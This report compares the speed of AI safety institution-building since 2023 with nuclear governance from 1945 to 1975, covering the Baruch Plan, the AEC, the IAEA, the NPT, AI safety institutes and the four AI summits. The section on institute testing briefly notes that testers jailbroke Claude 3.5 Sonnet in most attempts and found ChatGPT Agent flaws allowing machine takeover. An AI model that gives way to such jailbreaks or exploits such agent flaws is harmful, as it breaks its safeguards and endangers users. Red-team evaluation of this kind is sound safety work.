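# How fast AI safety institutions have been built since 2023, compared with the nuclear record

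## The claim that AI governance is moving faster, and what is needed to judge it

AI governance consists of the laws, public bodies, international agreements and company promises meant to shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It was mostly a specialist subject until OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) dates serious attention to the most advanced models from about then. Within a year the British government had held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and governments on several continents were setting up safety institutes.

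People who worry about AI repeatedly refer to nuclear governance, the agencies, inspections and treaties that followed the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. The IAEA was founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and check that states do not divert it to weapons. Commentators have also likened AI to electricity, contact with extraterrestrials and some fifty other things, but Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that the nuclear comparison has prevailed.

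Many people disagree about whether governments are building institutions for AI faster than their predecessors built them for nuclear weapons, partly because the word "institution" covers very different things.

### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model is no longer frontier AI once better ones appear. Some scholars instead include danger in the definition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses the term for highly capable models that could pose a severe risk to public safety.

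An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. According to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, leaving enforcement to others makes it easier for the institutes to work with developers. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation* is about a report by the researchers Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, who regard the institute as the first model of AI governance that different governments have copied in much the same form.

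A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or government that carries no legal penalty if broken, such as the safety pledge seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. Binding authority is the legal power to demand information, inspect, fine, license or stop an activity.

Nuclear governance includes at least three distinct jobs. Domestic regulation is a government's control over operators on its own territory, as when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a power station. Safeguards are international checks on governments, in which IAEA inspectors verify that a country has not moved material from civilian use into weapons. Arms control means limits that rival states accept on their own arsenals, such as a ceiling on missile launchers. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, combines a promise by most of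 its members never to acquire nuclear weapons with safeguards to check that they keep it.

Writers on AI propose counterparts to each of these, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats them as separate models. Comparing an AI safety institute with the IAEA therefore means comparing a national laboratory that tests companies' products with an international inspectorate that checks on states. LaRoche and Panda (2026) also give some reason to look at the national level first. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, they argue that governing the technology at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, for AI as for nuclear weapons.

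### The optimistic reading

In its strongest form the claim that AI governance is ahead runs like this:

1. After Hiroshima, governments took decades to build the institutions that contained the nuclear danger.
2. After the public alarm about AI, governments had the first institutions in place within about a year.
3. The nuclear institutions, late as they were, kept the danger within bounds.
4. So AI, which got its institutions much earlier, may prove at least as manageable.

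Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. The closest text is *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary published by the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore and written by Karryl Kim Sagun-Trajano, a research fellow there. Sagun-Trajano argued that regulating AI, "if done right", need not take decades as the nuclear process did, for two reasons. Wartime secrecy kept the bomb out of public debate until governments had used it, whereas people have debated AI's harms publicly. AI regulators can also borrow from a mature agency, while the founders of the IAEA had to start from nothing.

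That commentary was published in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, so it expresses a hope about institutions that did not yet exist. The observation that AI bodies then appeared within about a year, and the inference that AI is therefore as manageable as nuclear technology, are natural extensions of Sagun-Trajano's argument, but Sagun-Trajano did not write them.

The premise that nuclear governance worked has better-known defenders. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) call the nuclear regime an imperfect "proof of concept" for governing a coveted dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) worldwide. They concede that North Korea got its weapons anyway, but note that nearly eighty years have passed without an act of nuclear terrorism. President Kennedy expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s,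 and the political scientist Graham Allison (2024) counts nine in *The National Insecurity of AI*. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü argue that people have governed global risks before, including nuclear weapons, and must now do so for AI.

The best reason to think an early start helps is probably David Collingridge's dilemma about controlling technology, which Chesterman summarises. Intervention is easy early on, when nobody knows enough to aim it well, and harder later, once the risks are clearer. A government with testers already at work in the early period might learn enough to act before intervention becomes harder. That is an advantage if the government then acts. But Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) warned that moving too fast to control AI could also do harm.

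The claim that nuclear governance took "decades" fits the NPT, but not the first international authority, domestic control or early proposals. Sagun-Trajano's own dates run from December 1945, when the physicist Alvin Weinberg called for regulation before a Senate committee, to July 1957, when the IAEA came into being, a span of under twelve years. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, likewise gives "over a decade" for the first international nuclear authority. The US Atomic Energy Commission was running the American programme by 1947. A Financial Times op-ed, *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, recalls that the United States offered to put nuclear resources under United Nations control less than a year after Hiroshima. Anyone who counts summits and pledges as AI institutions has to decide whether to count that 1946 offer as well.

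### The opposite reading

Critics argue that the AI bodies are weak and that the technology moves too fast for them. People often make these two arguments together, but someone could accept either one alone.

Chesterman argues that the international response to AI is weak because it is overwhelmingly non-binding, and that the hard law that exists comes mostly from individual states and the European Union. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that seven rich states had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while more than a hundred countries had joined none. Within two years of the Bletchley summit, the British and American governments had renamed their safety institutes, and the 2025 summit had replaced "safety" in its title with "action". A handful of companies decide what to build and when to release it. Robinson, who cites the nuclear precedent with approval,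 is also dissatisfied with the AI record. After the 2024 summit in Seoul, she said through The Elders, a group of former leaders that she chaired, that AI safety could not be left to voluntary agreements between companies and a few nations.

Chesterman sees some value in weak obligations. Human rights norms grew in the twentieth century from commitments that many states joined precisely because the commitments required little, but such growth takes a long time.

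Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Allison wrote in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that arms control developed over decades, and that AI advances and spreads too quickly for negotiations of that length. They argued that restraints have to come before each society builds AI into its security structure. A year later Allison remarked that AI's pace made the path from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb seem to belong to another age. He predicted that, short of a catastrophe, Washington would be no more successful in limiting AI over the coming decade than it had been with social media.

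In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the worry with a thought experiment that compresses the century after 1925 into ten years. The Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Events speed up, but people do not think or learn faster and many institutions keep fixed schedules, so the effect is like living through the original century while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

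The same reasoning applies to founding dates. If one technology develops ten times as fast as another, a safety body that opens one year after the alarm has missed as much development as one that opens ten years after the alarm in the slower field. The IAEA's delay was close to ten years. The factor of ten is only an illustration. MacAskill and Moorhouse use it to describe a future in which AI does much of the world's research, and it does not measure the pace of AI development since 2023.

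Another argument is that AI institutions built quickly are likely to stay shallow because nothing terrible enough has happened yet. Chesterman argues that major change in the global order requires a crisis, and that Hiroshima was the crisis that led to the IAEA. Röhrlich thinks the story of leaders shocked into stopping proliferation is too simple. Several people in the early nuclear debates believed that nobody could prevent the spread of the bomb. When President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, he was also trying to claim leadership in the field and make nuclear technology respectable despite its dangers. If Röhrlich is right, the lack of a comparable AI crisis matters somewhat less than Chesterman suggests, because leaders built part of the nuclear order out of ordinary political self-interest.

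These sceptics still see value in nuclear history. Kissinger and Allison wanted an international agency comparable to the IAEA, and Allison calls the nuclear record a source of "inspiration". Others reject the nuclear model. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful across the whole economy, so a policy designed around a weapon starts from the wrong idea.

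### How scholars use the nuclear comparison

If comparisons were useful only for finding things to copy, that objection would make it pointless to compare how fast AI and nuclear governance developed. To test whether that is their only use, Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched scholarly databases and the web for works that focus on AI risk or governance and explicitly draw lessons from the nuclear domain. Hatz found 43 and sorted them by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

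Much of this work does not depend on AI and nuclear technology being alike. Some authors borrow concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back from a bid for dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. Other authors collect warnings, and still others cite the proposals of the 1940s to show that serious people have considered sweeping ideas before.

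A comparison can also be useful where the two cases differ. Inspectors can count and weigh nuclear material, but not software. Several authors worked out why nuclear verification would fail for AI, which led them to the idea of controlling advanced chips, the physical hardware that AI depends on.

Some of the works in Hatz's review bear on pace. Zaidi and Dafoe studied early plans, seriously discussed by great powers between 1944 and 1951, to give up national control of the bomb. The plans failed. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from limiting the spread of weapons. On that account, much of the long nuclear interval was spent waiting for political conditions, and slow administration explains little of it. A short interval for AI might therefore mean either that governments moved quickly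 or that they did only the part that needed no such conditions.

Hatz's favourable verdict on the analogy deserves slightly less weight because the review probably excluded some of the analogy's harshest critics when it left out works that don't engage closely with a nuclear case. Hatz also relays the reviewed authors' warnings that there is only one nuclear history and that nobody can rerun it to see what different institutions would have done.

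### What a fair comparison has to settle

Going by Hatz's descriptions, none of the 43 works compares the timing of the nuclear and AI sequences. The closest attempt is in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which gives the intervals from the first use of nuclear weapons in 1945 to the NPT in 1968, and from the large-scale use of chemical weapons in 1915 to their full ban in 1993. For AI, it uses the window between credible evidence of a dangerous capability and that capability's deployment, and conjectures that this window will be shorter than the historical intervals. The paper warns that these are not measured on the same basis, since the historical intervals were observed and the AI window is a guess about the future. No published study seems to have timed both records from stated starting points, so this report calculates the intervals in the following sections by subtracting one date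 from another.

Nearly all the difficulty in judging whether AI governance is moving faster than nuclear governance did lies in choosing what to compare. A fair comparison needs a start date for each technology, and starting the nuclear record at the discovery of fission in 1938 instead of at Hiroshima adds seven years. It needs a rule about what counts, because a list of bodies and pledges favours AI far more than a list of binding powers does. Speed can be measured in calendar time or by how far the technology grew before an institution arrived, and the comparison has to specify which. It also has to allow for who builds the technology, since governments made the first bombs and private companies make frontier AI, and for whether one country acted or many did. Finally, it has to follow the bodies after their founding, because an institute that opens early and then drifts into promoting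 the industry has not stayed ahead of the technology.

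## The nuclear record, 1945 to 1975

The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy on 15 November 1945, a little over three months after Hiroshima. By January 1947 a United Nations commission had debated and voted for a detailed American plan, and a new US agency had taken over the country's bombs and the factories that made them. The UN effort then collapsed. Most of the international institutions now associated with nuclear governance date from 1957 or later.

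### The first international commission

President Truman read the three leaders' nonbinding statement, now called the Agreed Declaration, to reporters at the White House. According to the transcript at the Truman Library (1945), the leaders conceded that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb, and that no system of safeguards would by itself stop a country set on building one. They offered to exchange basic science with any country that did the same, but would withhold the engineering until "effective enforceable safeguards" existed, because producing nuclear power took much the same methods as producing bombs. They also asked the United Nations to set up a commission to work out proposals.

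The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, took the idea to Moscow in December. According to *Negotiating International Control*, an official history from the US Department of Energy, the Soviet side put atomic energy last on a long agenda, then surprised Byrnes by agreeing to the idea with one change. The General Assembly would create the commission, but the commission would answer to the Security Council on matters of security. Most members of the Assembly leaned towards the United States, but the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the change gave it a way to stop the commission.

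The UN General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946 in its first resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946), which passed by 47 votes to none. The commission's members were the countries on the Security Council plus Canada. Its instructions, taken almost word for word from the Agreed Declaration, were to make proposals for sharing basic science, confining atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminating atomic weapons, and protecting countries that complied from those that cheated.

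When it was created, this commission could study the problem and make recommendations, but it could not inspect laboratories or give orders to governments. The UN General Assembly's terms required it to get the Security Council's approval even for its own rules of procedure.

### The American plan

Byrnes appointed a committee on 7 January 1946 to decide what the United States should propose. Its chairman, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson, sent back a plan on 17 March (Acheson 1946, covering letter in the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*). A board of consultants did most of the work in those ten weeks, led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, supplied most of the ideas.

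The consultants thought inspection alone would fail, because if each country ran its own uranium mines and plants, inspectors would have to spot a small diversion of material inside a large legal industry. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own and run everything that could lead to a bomb, and leave countries with research and power stations. Any national uranium plant would then be illegal, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also do its own research. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, the reasoning was that a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a new threat.

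In case the plan collapsed, the authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would start far ahead if governments seized the plants on their soil. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages, and would keep working on weapons until the authority existed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the consultants were wrong to expect that they could supply power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into a weapon, because no such fuel is possible.

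The consultants deliberately left out punishment to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the 75-year-old financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, added it. In a speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, he demanded that punishment for violators be certain and that no veto protect them. He also returned mining and refining to private companies and called for an early survey of Soviet uranium resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call the survey a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union would have revealed secrets at the start, while the United States would have given up little until late and could have withdrawn before then with little loss.

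### How the talks stalled

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered an alternative. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would consider ways to check compliance only after that. Each country would punish violations under its own law, and the Security Council veto would stay.

Both plans aimed to eliminate national nuclear weapons, but Baruch wanted inspection and control in place before the United States disarmed, while Gromyko wanted the United States to disarm before inspection began. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, and the Soviet Union had a secret programme to expose, so each side was asking the other to make nearly all of the first concessions.

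For six months neither side changed its position, and Baruch pressed for a vote. On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report built on the American plan by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a cable sent that evening, records Gromyko's objections that the majority was in effect rewriting the UN Charter by limiting the veto and that a ban on the weapons ought to come first. The New York Herald Tribune called the vote a "historic agreement" in a report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. According to the Department of Energy history, the plan had failed by early 1947.

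The commission needed two and a half more years to reach the same view. The dates come from the Eisenhower Library's *Disarmament Negotiations*, a chronology that officials compiled for the president, and from the UN's own documents:

- In March 1947 the Security Council urged the commission to prepare a draft treaty. In June the Soviet Union offered an international control commission with limited rights of inspection, still subject to the veto.
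- The majority reaffirmed the American plan in September 1947, by 10 votes to 1, and rejected the Soviet offer the following April.
- On 17 May 1948 the members voted 9 to 2 to adjourn indefinitely. In the *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948) they told the Council that they had reached an impasse and could not write the treaty.
- On 22 June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed the majority plan in the Security Council.
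- In November 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the plan anyway, by 40 votes to 6, and asked the main powers to look for some basis for agreement.

By June 1948 the American government was mostly building a public record. That month the State Department sent its UN delegation instructions for the Security Council debate. It wanted the debate finished before July, when Ukraine, a Soviet republic with its own UN seat, would take the chair. It told the delegates which resolution an ally should introduce after the Soviet veto. If the Soviet delegate unexpectedly voted yes, the Council was to adjourn its consideration until Washington sent further instructions.

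In June 1949 a working committee passed a resolution, printed by the State Department, finding that nobody had submitted anything new. According to the United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949), the full commission declared on 29 July that the differences were "irreconcilable at the Commission level" and that further discussion would only harden them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb one month later. In January 1952 the General Assembly dissolved the commission and gave its task to a new Disarmament Commission, in a resolution reprinted in the United Nations' *Political and Security Questions*.

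Baruch's changes certainly made the plan harder for the Soviet Union to accept, but the veto clause probably mattered less than the quarrel over it suggests. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, which other countries could make with or without the Security Council. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. In their account, by the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had, and both governments kept talking for propaganda.

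The evidence about Soviet intentions is thinner, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, because historians have written much less about the Soviet side. The Department of Energy history states that the Soviets never meant to negotiate seriously, based on an analysis by the American embassy and one private conversation in which a Soviet diplomat told an aide of Baruch's that the Soviet Union wanted no outside control. Gromyko's testimony supports this claim. In Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear security, quotes him as certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American ones. Gromyko wrote this some forty years later, but he had been present at the negotiations, and his account is unflattering to his own side.

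### The American agency

During the same months, Congress settled how to control nuclear technology inside the United States. Truman endorsed a first bill on 3 October 1945, less than two months after Hiroshima. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb programme, testified that a new commission needed sweeping powers, while many scientists at the project's laboratories complained about the bill. Truman withdrew his support before the end of the year. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement on 20 December. Groves opposed it, according to the Atomic Archive, because he thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role too small. Most of the delay came from this argument over military and civilian control. Hardly anyone involved doubted that the government should control the technology.

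Truman signed McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946, just under a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilians, took over from the army on 1 January 1947.

The commissioners started with more binding authority than any international nuclear body has had since. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress made them owners of all the country's plutonium and enriched uranium, and gave them control over what everybody else did with nuclear material:

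- Nobody could possess or transfer plutonium or enriched uranium without the AEC's authorisation. The AEC had to take it back from any user who failed to meet its safety standards.
- Nobody could transfer or export uranium or thorium ore, once mined, without an AEC licence, except in trivial amounts.
- The AEC could demand records, inspect laboratories and contractors, and send investigators to look into ore deposits "with or without consent".
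- It could make atomic bombs, with the president's consent at least once a year.
- Anyone who passed on nuclear secrets in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty, if a jury recommended it.

Little of the Act dealt with public safety. Congress wrote that "the common defense and security" came before every other purpose, and most of the Act concerns secrets and supplies. The commissioners could set health and safety standards, but they also made the weapons and promoted the technology, and Congress left all three jobs with them until 1975. Before they could license a civilian reactor, they had to report to Congress, through the president, on the social, economic and international effects of the new use, and then wait ninety days while Congress was in session. Private companies got a practical route to owning reactors in 1954, when Congress rewrote the Act.

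Congress also provided that any later international agreement would override the Act wherever the two conflicted. If the talks in New York had succeeded, the Baruch Plan could therefore have taken effect without a fight over the AEC's powers. Another clause barred the AEC from sharing industrial know-how with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The ban covered Britain and Canada, whose leaders had signed the Agreed Declaration with Truman nine months earlier.

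### What came after the talks failed

President Eisenhower revived the idea of an international agency in his Atoms for Peace speech to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He asked much less of governments than Baruch had. They would donate some uranium to an agency, which would distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The plan did not require any government to disarm or surrender a mine, so governments no longer had to agree on who would do so first.

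The IAEA grew out of that speech, and its statute came into force on 29 July 1957, eight years after the UN commission had declared its differences irreconcilable. At first the agency could check only material and equipment that it had supplied or that governments had asked it to watch. It had no right to enter any plant without the government's agreement, including the weapons plants of the nuclear powers. The agency's board did not adopt its first safeguards rules until 1961, and those covered only smaller reactors.

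Limits on the weapons themselves came later still. In September 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a US body, to do research, advise the president and prepare for negotiations. The agency could not reduce the arsenal itself, because Congress required a treaty or further legislation for that. In June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up the hotline, a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow for emergencies. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. All three countries continued testing underground. The treaty came into force in October without inspectors, because each side could detect the other's forbidden tests from outside its territory.

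Governments began signing the NPT in July 1968, and it took effect on 5 March 1970. From then on, members without nuclear weapons were bound not to acquire them, and nuclear-armed members were bound not to help them do so. Inspections came later, because each non-nuclear member still had to negotiate a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and had up to two years to do it. The nuclear-armed members promised to pursue disarmament "in good faith", with no deadline.

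Robichaud in Asterisk compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. France and China stayed out, as did several countries with weapons programmes, including India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Governments that exported nuclear equipment responded by agreeing on a list of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. Membership of the treaty rose from 46 countries to 91 by 1975. Robichaud gives more credit to the strengthening of the treaty than to its signing.

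The superpowers first capped their own arsenals in May 1972, when they signed the two agreements that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). In the Interim Agreement they froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, though both could still put more warheads on each missile. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty they limited defences against missiles, since a country that felt safe from attack might be more willing to attack. They checked compliance mainly by satellite.

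The last body in the sequence, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, opened on 19 January 1975. It took over the licensing and inspection of civilian nuclear plants from the AEC, which had already been regulating them.

### Three tracks

The table shows how long after 6 August 1945 each step was taken. For treaties, the date is when they came into force.

| Date | Since Hiroshima | Step | Track | Power on the first day | Fate |
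|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1945 | 3 months | Agreed Declaration | Safeguards and arms control | None, a request to the UN | Led to the UN commission ten weeks later |
| Jan 1946 | 5½ months | UN Atomic Energy Commission | Safeguards and arms control | Could study and recommend | Deadlocked, dissolved in 1952 |
| Mar 1946 | 7 months | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Safeguards and arms control | None, advice to the US government | Baruch adapted it |
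| June 1946 | 10 months | Baruch Plan | Safeguards and arms control | None, a proposal | Soviet veto in 1948 |
| Aug 1946 | 12 months | US Atomic Energy Act | Domestic regulation | Legal basis for the AEC, with criminal penalties | Congress rewrote it in 1954 |
| Jan 1947 | 17 months | AEC | Domestic regulation | Could own, license, inspect and take back material, and make bombs | Congress split it up in 1975 |
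| Dec 1953 | 8 years | Atoms for Peace | Safeguards | None, a speech | Led to the IAEA |
| July 1957 | 12 years | IAEA | Safeguards | Could inspect what it supplied or what governments offered | Still operating, with a much larger job under the NPT |
| Sept 1961 | 16 years | Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Arms control | Could research, advise and prepare talks | Joined the State Department in 1999 |
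| June 1963 | 18 years | Hotline agreement | Arms control, loosely | Emergency messages only | Later upgraded |
| Oct 1963 | 18 years | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Arms control | Binding ban on tests above ground, no inspectors | Still in force |
| Mar 1970 | 24½ years | NPT | Safeguards, with a promise of arms control | Binding ban on acquiring weapons, inspections to follow | Extended indefinitely in 1995 |
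| Oct 1972 | 27 years | SALT I and ABM Treaty | Arms control | Binding caps on launchers and missile defences | Launcher freeze expired in 1977, and the US left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| Jan 1975 | 29 years | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Domestic regulation | Could license, inspect and shut down civilian plants | Still operating |

The table covers three tracks that moved at very different speeds. Read from top to bottom, it looks like one process that started quickly, stopped for most of a decade and then advanced slowly.

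Domestic regulation was fast. The United States had a law with criminal penalties in twelve months and a working agency in seventeen, and needed only one legislature and one president to agree. Later domestic changes fixed problems in this original system.

Creating an international body with inspectors took about twelve years, and giving those inspectors general rules took about four more. Countries had to consent before anyone could inspect them. Even now, as Robichaud explains, the IAEA cannot impose conditions that a state has not accepted.

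Arms control was the slowest to develop because it required agreement between two rivals who each believed the other might cheat. Apart from the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions and military activity in Antarctica, the superpowers accepted no binding limit on what they did with their weapons for 18 years after 1945, and no limit on how many they could deploy for nearly 27.

In 1946 the Americans tried to settle safeguards and arms control in one bargain, so the early rows of the table carry both labels. Later efforts may have succeeded partly because they dealt with the two separately. Eisenhower could offer an agency because he did not ask for disarmament with it, and the superpowers could ban atmospheric tests because the ban needed no inspectors. But the safeguards that resulted were weaker. The authority Baruch proposed would have owned every country's dangerous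 nuclear plants, while the IAEA of 1957 checked a few things that governments had volunteered.

### Why 1957 and 1970 are the wrong starting points

Nuclear governance began before the IAEA was founded in 1957 or the NPT started in 1970. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nonproliferation Turns 60* (2005) dates the first international proposal against the spread of the bomb to November 1945, and by 1957 the AEC had been regulating for ten years. Dating the beginning to the IAEA or the NPT is a common mistake that makes the nuclear response look twelve or twenty-five years late. Someone who looks only at American reactor safety can make the same mistake with 1975.

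The mistake is easy to make because the IAEA and the NPT still exist, while the UN commission left no building or staff. A list based on today's organisations therefore omits the commission, which was both the quickest international step in the nuclear record and its clearest failure. The omission is especially misleading in a comparison with AI bodies, nearly all of which are too new to have been forgotten.

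The international committee created in January 1946 was told to work quickly, but it could only study and recommend, so its creation did not establish international control of the bomb. The first international nuclear institution took five and a half months to create if such a body counts, and twelve years if the institution must be able to inspect something.

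## The AI record: institutes, summits and company pledges

Most of the AI safety arrangements that governments and companies have made since 2023 are voluntary. A company that lets government staff test a model, or a minister who signs a declaration, can stop cooperating without breaking a law. The early AI bodies are therefore closer to the UN commission of 1946, which could study and recommend, than to the American AEC.

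### The institutes

In the spring of 2023 the British government set up a taskforce on frontier AI. That June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give it early access to their models. On 2 November, at the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, had announced an American counterpart the day before. The US government put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards.

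Other governments followed over the next fifteen months:

- Japan opened an institute in February 2024, inside a government agency for information technology.
- Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University in May 2024.
- Canada launched an institute on 12 November 2024, largely to fund and carry out research.
- South Korea opened one on 27 November 2024, inside a state-funded electronics laboratory.
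- India announced one on 30 January 2025, with a central office that supports projects at universities and other partners.
- France announced one the next day, as a way for existing agencies to work together, with no new legal entity.

In February 2025 Chinese researchers launched an association of existing universities and laboratories as a counterpart, and Australia announced its own institute that November.

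The British institute employs technical staff who test models themselves, whereas India's mostly coordinates other people's research. None of the institutes opened with the power to demand a model from a company, search its premises or delay a release. Some lists of institutes include the European Union's AI Office, but its staff enforce a law.

### How an institute tests a model

Testing starts with an agreement between an institute and a developer. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum that gave the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The British institute has similar understandings with developers. The company decides which version the testers see and how long they have. Sometimes it supplies a version without the usual safeguards so that testers can find out what the underlying model can do.

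Staff at the British and American institutes published two joint tests from late 2024, one of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and one of OpenAI's o1. They looked mainly at whether the models could help with hacking, biological work and software development. They asked exam-style questions, set tasks for the models to carry out with software tools, and had specialists test them in their own fields, then compared the results with those of earlier models. On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best earlier model solved 35%, though those scores are long out of date. The American staff also tried to get Sonnet to answer requests it was meant to refuse, using publicly known methods, and succeeded in most cases.

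The testers give their findings to the company first. If they publish anything, it may come too late to affect the launch. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet four weeks before the joint report on it came out, and OpenAI released o1 about two weeks before the report on that model. The British institute's first published results, in May 2024, covered five models that were already on sale and identified them only by colours.

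The testers can warn ministers or publish their findings, but they cannot impose fines or stop a company from releasing the model on schedule. They might also lose access to the next model if they quarrel with the company in public. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

Even so, companies do sometimes act on what testers tell them. In 2025 American government testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws could have taken over the machine the agent was working on. OpenAI repaired them within one business day. Voluntary testing succeeded here, but the case was fairly easy because the repair was quick and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to make it. Acting on a finding that called for months of delay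 would be much harder.

In 2026 the American government tried to make its early access to models more regular. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, President Trump ordered officials in June to draw up a voluntary framework giving the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) described the negotiations in July. Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information reported that they were still refusing to release details in early November. So outsiders cannot tell what the companies agreed to, or what testers are supposed to do if a model fails.

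### Four summits

The British government hosted 27 other countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. All 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. They recognised that frontier AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, and they agreed to keep talking. They also commissioned a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to write a scientific report on AI risks, which has since become a regular publication.

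On the second day a smaller group, which did not include China, discussed testing. Ten governments, the European Union and the leading developers backed a plan for governments to help test models before and after release. The plan came closer than any other part of the summit to establishing a working practice, though it did not require developers to hand over models.

The South Korean and British governments held the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement saying they would work out, with the next summit in mind, the thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the statement. Sixteen companies also made pledges, which were more substantive than the governments' statements.

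France and India chaired the third summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain, which had founded the first institutes, refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the meeting against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and contained too little on national security. The statement included none of the risk thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul. The most tangible result was probably Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI projects that started with $400 million.

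India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Nearly ninety countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The text is voluntary and deals largely with access to AI and its economic benefits. Several developers also agreed to share aggregate data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

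The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, and the subject widened from catastrophic risk to nearly everything people might want from AI. A broader text was presumably easier to sign. No government accepted a limit in any of the four declarations on what it or its companies could build.

### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

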